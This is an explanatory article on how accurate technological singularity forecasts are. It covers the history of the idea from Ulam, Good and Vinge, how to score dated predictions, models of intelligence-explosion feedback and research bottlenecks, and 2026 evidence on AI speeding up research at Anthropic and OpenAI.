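# The accuracy of technological singularity forecasts and of the timelines built on them

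## What a singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machines smarter than people make technology advance far faster than ever before. A singularity forecast is a dated prediction that depends on such a period occurring. Forecasters usually claim that machines will match or surpass human intelligence by a certain year, that research will then speed up enormously, and that feats that now look centuries away, such as travel to other stars, will therefore come within decades.

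The word "singularity" comes from physics, where it means the point at the centre of a black hole. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that the laws of science and the ability to predict fail there, and the Long Now Foundation quotes him to explain the metaphor. People have applied the word to human affairs since at least Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on as people knew it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task designs an even better machine.

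Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, tied the word *singularity* to smarter-than-human minds in a short 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints part of it, along with a 2001 interview in which Vinge explained how his view differed from von Neumann's. Both men expected technology to change the world in ways no one could know in advance, but Vinge thought this would happen because people would create something smarter than themselves. His best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought the idea to a large readership with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

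### Three senses of the word

Writers have since used the term for many different things. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, ranging from self-improving technology to the moment when growth begins to slow down. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought most uses fall into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described nearly the same groups in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he separated a modest claim from a strong one in each.

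An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, which then improves AI faster. In Yudkowsky's strong version, the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The philosopher David Chalmers treated this loop as the core meaning of "singularity". *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) divides the process into stages, starting with machines at least as intelligent as an average person, then machines more intelligent than any person, and finally machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

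Vinge's sense of "singularity" is a prediction horizon. Nobody can foresee what a mind much smarter than their own will do, just as nobody can predict the next move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, without playing chess at its level. The strong version of this claim is that the future becomes wholly unpredictable once such minds appear.

The accelerating-change version of the singularity does not depend on a single event. Kurzweil described the singularity as a "future period" of technical change so rapid that it permanently transforms human life. On this view, advances in technology speed up further advances, and progress follows smooth exponential curves. The strong version adds that forecasters can therefore use these curves to predict fairly precisely when a given machine will appear.

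Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 assumes that the same trend will continue after smarter-than-human designers arrive, and that people today can predict that far ahead. The first assumption contradicts the strong claim of an intelligence explosion, and the second contradicts that of a prediction horizon.

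Forecasts of starships infer rapid progress from an intelligence explosion or a curve of accelerating technology, then predict a particular achievement beyond the point where prediction is supposed to fail. Vinge recognized this difficulty at the outset, writing in the *Omni* piece that the singularity "makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". Yet ten years later he expected that developments people had thought were a million years away would probably come within the next century. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if events after the singularity can't be predicted, a forecaster can date the arrival of superintelligent machines but not any later achievement.

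Most singularity forecasts require only a large speed-up. Critics commonly object that a technological singularity is physically impossible because a mathematical singularity is a point where some quantity becomes infinite, but this objection doesn't apply to any of the three senses. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress in a finite time plausible. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite and merely look vertical to unenhanced humans, and Chalmers set the infinite case aside as a "very strict" usage.

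### From arrival to event

Suppose the machines do arrive. Before a ship leaves for another star, or a drug that halts ageing reaches a pharmacy, two further stretches of time have to pass. Researchers, human or artificial, must work out how to do the thing, and faster thinking shortens that stretch. Then someone must build it, test it and, in the case of a ship, make the journey, and faster thinking does not shorten that. As a sum (the notation is plain bookkeeping and belongs to none of the writers above):

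event date = arrival date + W/s + D

W is the research still to do, in years at today's pace. The speed-up, s, is how many times faster research advances with AI than it would without it. D is the fixed delay, the time that faster thinking cannot remove. If an achievement needs 200 years of research at today's pace, AI makes research ten times faster, and building and testing take 20 years, the event comes 200/10 + 20 = 40 years after arrival. With the same W and D, other speed-ups give these results:

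| Speed-up (s) | Research time (W/s) | Fixed delay (D) | Years from arrival to event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| infinite | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A tenfold speed-up cuts 200 years to 20, so any further speed-up, however large, can save at most 20 more years. Two people who disagree widely about how intelligent the machines will be may therefore predict nearly the same event date, but each year of difference in D shifts that date by a year.

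Real forecasts contain the same quantities, though forecasters seldom separate them. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes a prediction by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That is roughly a tenfold compression, although pairing the extremes gives a range from fivefold to twentyfold. But the five to ten years are calendar years, so they include the delays. If a century of progress takes ten years, and four of those are spent on clinical trials that nobody can speed up, the research itself must run about 17 times faster than today.

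A second complication is that the speed-up can itself change over time, as in Kurzweil's forecast. He expected the pace of progress to double every decade, so that 25 calendar years would bring a century of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. A single division, W/s, then no longer works, and one has to add up the progress year by year. Kurzweil's figure follows if each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end, since ten years at double the pace, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the same century of progress takes about 30 years.

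Delays can also hold back the speed-up itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest lag because it requires only training new models, while chip production has the longest because it requires building new factories. Software gains might sustain an explosion on their own or, if they can't, together with better chip technology. The growth of s has to wait for new factories only if that combination also falls short.

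The sum can also overestimate the time until the event, because every delay is added after the research ends. Engineers can start building while scientists are still doing the research.

People disagree about how much of D is really fixed. Amodei argued that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what AI can do for science, however smart it gets. A reader who quotes him in the forum post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* did not see how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or avoid most of those bottlenecks. The objection is reasonable, because if a better method can replace a ten-year test with a one-year test, the delay was never fixed at ten years. Anyone who assigns a number to D is therefore also predicting what smarter researchers will fail to invent. The most certain delays are those set by physics, such as the time light takes to travel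 a given distance.

### What makes a forecast scorable

Resolution is the decision, after a prediction's deadline, on whether it came true. "Within thirty years" is a poor deadline because it moves each time someone repeats it. Vinge acknowledged this problem in 1993. The writer Charles Platt had observed that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers defined "before long" as "within centuries" and "soon after" as "within decades". These are real deadlines, although no one alive today will live to see the longer one pass.

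The forecaster must also say what would make the forecast true. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) cite a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040 and remark that readers must study the original carefully to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not.

The choice of definition can shift a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to adopt the machines too, it was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use this 69-year gap to argue that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI (artificial general intelligence,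 an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) comes from people forecasting different things. Some forecast what a machine can do, some its use across the economy, and others a transformed society. In the formula, a forecaster who dates arrival by capability alone must include the time for adoption in D, or the forecast will omit it.

A forecast also claims a probability, whether stated or implied. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) separates writers who hold that advanced AI will inevitably transform society from those who hold only that it probably will. In scoring terms, the first group assigns a probability of 100 percent and the second assigns something less. The usual penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't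 happen, the penalty is 1 for a forecast of 100 percent, 0.64 for 80 percent and 0.25 for 50 percent. A single miss at 80 percent is weak evidence of overconfidence, but a forecaster who misses half of twenty such predictions is overconfident.

Each uncertain claim added to a forecast makes the whole forecast less likely. Suppose someone gives even odds that the machines arrive by the deadline, even odds that a large enough speed-up follows if they do, and even odds that the delay is short enough if both of those happen. The whole forecast then has one chance in eight. One of these claims can also be wrong without the others being wrong. Armstrong and colleagues class dated milestones and conditional scenarios as different types of prediction, and a singularity forecast combines the two. If the arrival date passes with no such machine, the date was wrong, but the claim about what would follow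 from the machine remains untested.

### A date, a median and a most likely year

People who forecast a year may mean at least three different things: the most likely year, the median or the mean. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8 percent chance to AGI arriving in 2027, 12 percent to 2028 and 8 percent to each year from 2029 to 2033, with the remaining 40 percent spread thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2028, but the median, the year by which the running total passes one half, is 2032. The mean can't be calculated because "never" has no date, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians. If 2028 ends without AGI, a flat prediction of "2028" has failed, but this forecaster had given AGI only a 20 percent chance of arriving by then.

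Readers can mistake the year in a scenario for a forecaster's median. *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a median for AGI of 2031 that month, four years later than the year in the title. His median moved to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said the group had tried to write down what it thought most likely, and conceded that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

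A model's output is also distinct from a forecaster's overall judgment. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lists its members' all-things-considered forecasts separately from its models' results on its website. Two variants of the 2025 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong or leave something out.

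### What anyone can check in December 2026

Some forecast dates have already passed. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century. Vinge's window ends in 2030. A forecast with a median in the 2030s can't be resolved yet, but readers can see how far the forecaster has moved it. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether its forecasters are well calibrated, meaning whether the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

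The fixed delay can be checked now, at least for existing technology, because factories, clinical trials and spacecraft have track records. W is the hardest part to test, and may remain so, because it measures how long research would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe once AI is doing much of the work. Amodei's forecast will be hard to judge for the same reason, since it compares real progress with what human biologists would have achieved on their own.

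There is now some evidence of the speed-up, but only for parts of the work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports surveys of Anthropic's employees in which the estimated gain in coding speed rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The forecasters who cite these figures suspect that the staff overestimate. Even if the estimates are accurate, they cover only coding at one company, while s in the formula covers all the research that an achievement needs. If coding takes half of a project's time and the rest goes no faster, a fourfold gain in coding speed makes the whole project 1.6 times faster.

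## Why smarter machines would speed up technology

The case for a large speed-up goes back to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

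Given the definition, the first step is hard to fault. The repetition is harder to justify, and Chalmers set out the argument for it in 2010. People designed the first machine, so it can't be better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine better than any they could, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. The argument is sound, but it shows only that each machine can design a better one, not how much better the new one would be.

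Chalmers rebuilt the argument on three premises, which are that people will build human-level AI, the first of his stages, that this will soon lead to the second stage, and that the second will soon lead to the third. He defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it too. The second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Learning algorithms can be improved in this way, but copying a brain is not extendible, because a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original.

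The third premise, Good's loop, requires a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level, even though every machine designs a better one.

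Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious structural obstacle. He still leaned towards the thesis, because small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, whom he credited with designing the computer, something an average person would not have done. This is thin evidence, because Turing built on mathematics and engineering developed by many others, and one example can't show how returns would change over fifty generations. Chalmers also made every premise conditional on no disaster, shortage or deliberate decision getting in the way, and he thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will to build such machines.

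### Machines that think faster

A machine could also speed up research simply by thinking faster, without being any cleverer. Chalmers credits this version to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the best-known statement is in *Staring Into The Singularity*, an essay that Yudkowsky put online in November 1996. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles for every two years of researchers' work. Once machines equal to people do that work, the years that count are the machines' own. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

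2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

An infinite number of doublings fits into four years. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduced the opening lines of Yudkowsky's essay, which put the result in 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware trends.

The sum of these shrinking doubling times leaves no time for manufacturing. After ten doublings, the machines think 1,024 times as fast as people and the next doubling is due in 17 hours, by which time someone must have designed, made and installed a new generation of chips. If each generation also needs three months of factory time, the intervals become 2.25 years, 1.25 years, nine months and so on, shrinking towards three months. With this modest fixed delay, speed settles into ordinary exponential growth instead of becoming infinite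 within a finite time. Ten years after human equivalence, the machines have doubled in speed 24 times and are about 17 million times faster, which would still be extraordinary.

Eugene Leitl, who replied to Yudkowsky on a mailing list the day the essay appeared, doubted that faster hardware made people work faster. His older home computer had started in about a second and let him program immediately, while his newer one needed a lot of software before he could start working on his problem.

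### One equation for the feedback

A single equation can represent both arguments. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose it grows according to

dA/dt = cA^r

The left side is the rate of growth, c sets the initial pace, and r says how strongly capability feeds back into progress. At r = 0 better AI gives no help and A rises in a straight line. At r = 1, AI that is twice as capable makes progress twice as fast. If A starts at 1, the solution is

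A(t) = e^(ct) when r = 1

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)ct]^(1/(1 − r)) otherwise

With c = 0.1 a year, all three curves below start out growing at 10 percent a year:

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After five years, the difference between the curves is still small enough for ordinary measurement error to hide. Their doubling times differ because each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, which is 41 percent longer when r = 0.5 and 29 percent shorter when r = 1.5. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the research group Epoch AI borrows Ajeya Cotra's names for these two outcomes, "fizzle" and "foom". Yudkowsky's series is the same equation with r = 2 and c = 0.25.

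Whenever r is above 1, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, in this case after 1/((r − 1)c) = 20 years. This is a finite-time singularity, and people who fit such curves to world history get their dates from it. No real process can follow the curve to its end, because computing uses energy and matter, which are finite, and signals can't travel faster than light. Long before those limits are reached, the remaining improvements may become so hard to find that r falls below 1. So the equation must stop being true by the date on which the curve becomes infinite, but it doesn't indicate whether A will be 10 or 10 million when that happens.

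Kurzweil's model does not have this problem. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to the resources that people spend on computing, which grow exponentially. This is equivalent to r = 1 with a c that rises every year, and it produces double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such growth eventually overtakes growth at any fixed rate, but it is finite on every date, so Kurzweil can't have taken his year for the singularity from a point where this curve becomes infinite.

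### Research gets harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the progress that a given amount of research produced halved about every 13 years. These findings contradict the assumption in Yudkowsky's series that every doubling takes the same two years of work.

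Rising difficulty does not rule out an explosion, though. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take three papers and 4.5 instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and continuing the pattern gives infinitely many doublings within eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

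Researchers measure this balance by asking how many times a technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They also call this number r, but it differs from the exponent above, so it is written R here. If the number of AIs doing research grows in proportion to AI's efficiency, and twice as many of them do twice as much research, then r = 2 − 1/R. Under this formula, r is above 1 exactly when R is, so an explosion needs R above 1. Yudkowsky's case, in which difficulty doesn't rise, corresponds to an infinite R.

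By this measure, the findings of Bloom and his co-authors are mixed. Their figures imply an R of about 5 for the density of computer chips, because density grew faster than research effort, even though effort rose 18-fold. Forethought cites similar estimates by Tom Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom's figures imply an R of only about a third. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in accumulated research raises productivity tenfold.

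Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had raised a related objection in 2011 in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, written with Mark Greaves. He argued that understanding of intelligence would not advance as fast as chips because of a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need. Kurzweil replied within days that the brain's design cannot be as intricate as Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes, only around half of which concern the brain, and because the brain repeats the same patterns of circuitry.

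Kurzweil's reply establishes less than he wanted, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, just as a small computer program can be baffling. But Allen was wrong to assume that machine intelligence would have to wait for a science of the mind. Engineers built today's AI by training large networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without first working out how the brain thinks. The only part of the brake that survives is the general claim that research gets harder, which depends on R in each field.

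### The slowest task and the shortage of computers

Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work in a laboratory and people must do the rest. Even if all the human staff move to that last tenth and the machines do their share instantly, the laboratory can work at most ten times faster unless something can substitute for the human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit. It separates gains in efficiency, which let AI do more of its existing tasks with the same computing power, from gains in capability, which let AI take over tasks from people. Only gains in capability can raise the limit. In the laboratory example, cutting the human share from a tenth to a twentieth doubles the maximum speed-up to 20 times.

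Even if AI did every task, it would still need computers to test its ideas. Perhaps the most disputed point in the whole argument is whether better thinking can replace those experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares two models of research at AI companies, with opposite results. In the first, thinking is a good substitute for computing power, so the feedback loop could continue on a fixed stock of chips. The second accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. In that model, thinking and computing power hardly substitute for each other, so extra thinking achieves very little without extra chips.

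In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a milder assumption, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. If the same factor applied to other research, 200 years of work would take less than seven.

Forethought describes several ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software lets each experiment use less of it, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Machine researchers could catch bugs before a run starts and stop the run as soon as the result is clear. Training a new system now takes months, but a 30-fold gain in efficiency could let developers cut that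 time to a third while training a system ten times larger.

Small experiments may not show how well a method will work at a larger scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which brings large gains at high levels of computing power but relatively small ones at low levels. A laboratory that ran only small experiments might have overlooked it.

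### What the estimates of R come to

Forethought's 2025 study collected these central estimates of R, all but the last from work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated R |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

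The image-recognition figure is the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is a very rough estimate, calculated by dividing a 28 percent annual improvement in algorithms by 7 percent annual growth in programmers and computer-science degrees. Forethought settled on a range of 1 to 4, partly because efficiency figures miss new abilities. It lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing.

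Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for Epoch AI give less support to the idea of an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they first measured research effort by counting published papers and got central estimates of R above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They then used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while language models' training efficiency improved about threefold a year. Giving computing power two thirds of the weight, they got an R just under 1. For a scenario in which the amount of thinking grows but computing power does not, they divide every estimate by three, which puts all of them below 1.

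The value of R makes a large difference within Forethought's range for fixed hardware. If fully automated research achieves its first doubling in a month, then with R at 2, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity in under three and a half months. With R at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so AI software improves eightfold in seven months and then needs another eight months for the next doubling. Early gains could be large even if progress then slows, and Forethought calculates that an R of 0.7 would still give roughly a 30-fold improvement in the first year.

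Better statistics of the same kind may not narrow the range much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that existing estimates measure only how efficiently developers can train a model, not how efficiently they can run it. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from more chips. Ho and Whitfill add that the OpenAI figures may err in the other direction, making R look too low, because they leave out academic research, which grew more slowly.

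Another problem is that economists designed the underlying model for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Taken literally, it implies that an infinite number of researchers would finish their work immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that experiments take time and that some discoveries have to come in order. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers, although tests at the largest scale would need the resources of a leading AI company.

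### Better AI and better everything else

R measures doublings of efficiency, which differ from doublings of ability. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows that chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. The post uses this as evidence against Good's argument. But a 100-point lead always means winning about 64 percent of the time, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had warned that an explosion on one scale of intelligence may not appear on another. The useful scale for a forecaster is how quickly the machines solve problems that people care about.

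Those problems mostly lie outside AI, but Vinge offered a reason in 1993 to expect rapid progress there too. Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at far higher speed would outpace people by a similar margin. The argument is persuasive where the rules are well understood, as in plotting an orbit or laying out a chip. It is much less persuasive for developing a new drug, because nobody yet knows enough about the body to simulate all of a drug's effects.

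In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse model research effort as C^γ × P^(1 − γ), where C is thinking, P is physical labour and equipment, and γ is the weight of thinking. If γ is 0.6, a thousand times more thinking with P unchanged yields only about 63 times more research effort. They allow that extra effort may also take a few years to produce any new technology. They still expect a technology explosion to expand industry rapidly, which would raise P as well.

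Computing has grown explosively for decades, but little of that growth has spread to the rest of the economy. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), American productivity rose by 112 percent from 1950 to 1984 but by only 73 percent from 1985 to 2019, when the internet and mobile phones arrived. The essay still predicts a larger effect from AI because AI can take over people's work, whereas many recent digital gadgets mainly gave people new entertainment.

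## Whether AI has begun to speed up progress

A speed-up should appear first in research on AI itself, and in August 2026 Anthropic let outsiders look for one at the company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff there until late October and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

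### Progress inside Anthropic

METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, but its staff would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

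The result depends on which models and tests one counts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or the company may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks. According to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warned that messier work, which is harder to grade, may not have accelerated in the same way.

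Even if the 1.9 figure were firm, finding the speed-up s would require knowing how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas s compares research with AI to the same research without it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace. That makes s about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). Applying the same share to the 1.4 figure gives about 1.3.

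Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment for the work. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's contribution.

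Anthropic's published estimate was slightly lower, with the company reporting in August that AI had greatly increased research speed but had not doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

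### One jump or a feedback loop

The assessment led a number of forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner, but the same scores may have a less dramatic explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's pace of progress on the public index had also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later. The best models in the industry did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later. Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI doing research, because the AI agents of the time weren't good enough.

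Epoch AI supports the first half of this argument. It examined four capability measures, and three accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth did not, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has continued, and METR's evidence on that point is largely redacted.

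A second alternative is that Anthropic made one unusually large model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace before or after, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper than before also fitted the data quite well. On that reading, the acceleration is real but smaller. Another year of scores would help, because the line should be straight from here on if the improvement was a one-off, but should keep getting steeper if there is a strong feedback loop.

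If AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, derives this in two steps. Capability is the product of training compute and software efficiency. If each normally supplies half the growth and only software accelerates, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving software takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If software progress is proportional to the square root of each, and the supply of computers grows no faster than before, tripling software progress takes nine times as much work.

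Cotra allows a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If researchers' work is given a weight of two thirds instead of half, the top of the range falls from nine to about five.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models, close to Cotra's ten. But people judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer when they used AI tools, yet afterwards thought the tools had made them faster. METR began a new trial with newer tools that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, considered its data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Anthropic's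 *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

### OpenAI's training results

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 language models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, without relying on tests or surveys. Models learn to make these predictions during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

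For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct fragment used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown instead.

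A backlog could explain much of this. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. The bend in METR's chart does coincide with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research arriving at once. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. A two-year backlog is therefore enough to explain the change only if the old rate was abnormally slow, which is plausible if OpenAI couldn't scale up its training. It can't be determined from the data, because a straight line through the earlier years doesn't show what OpenAI would have achieved with larger runs.

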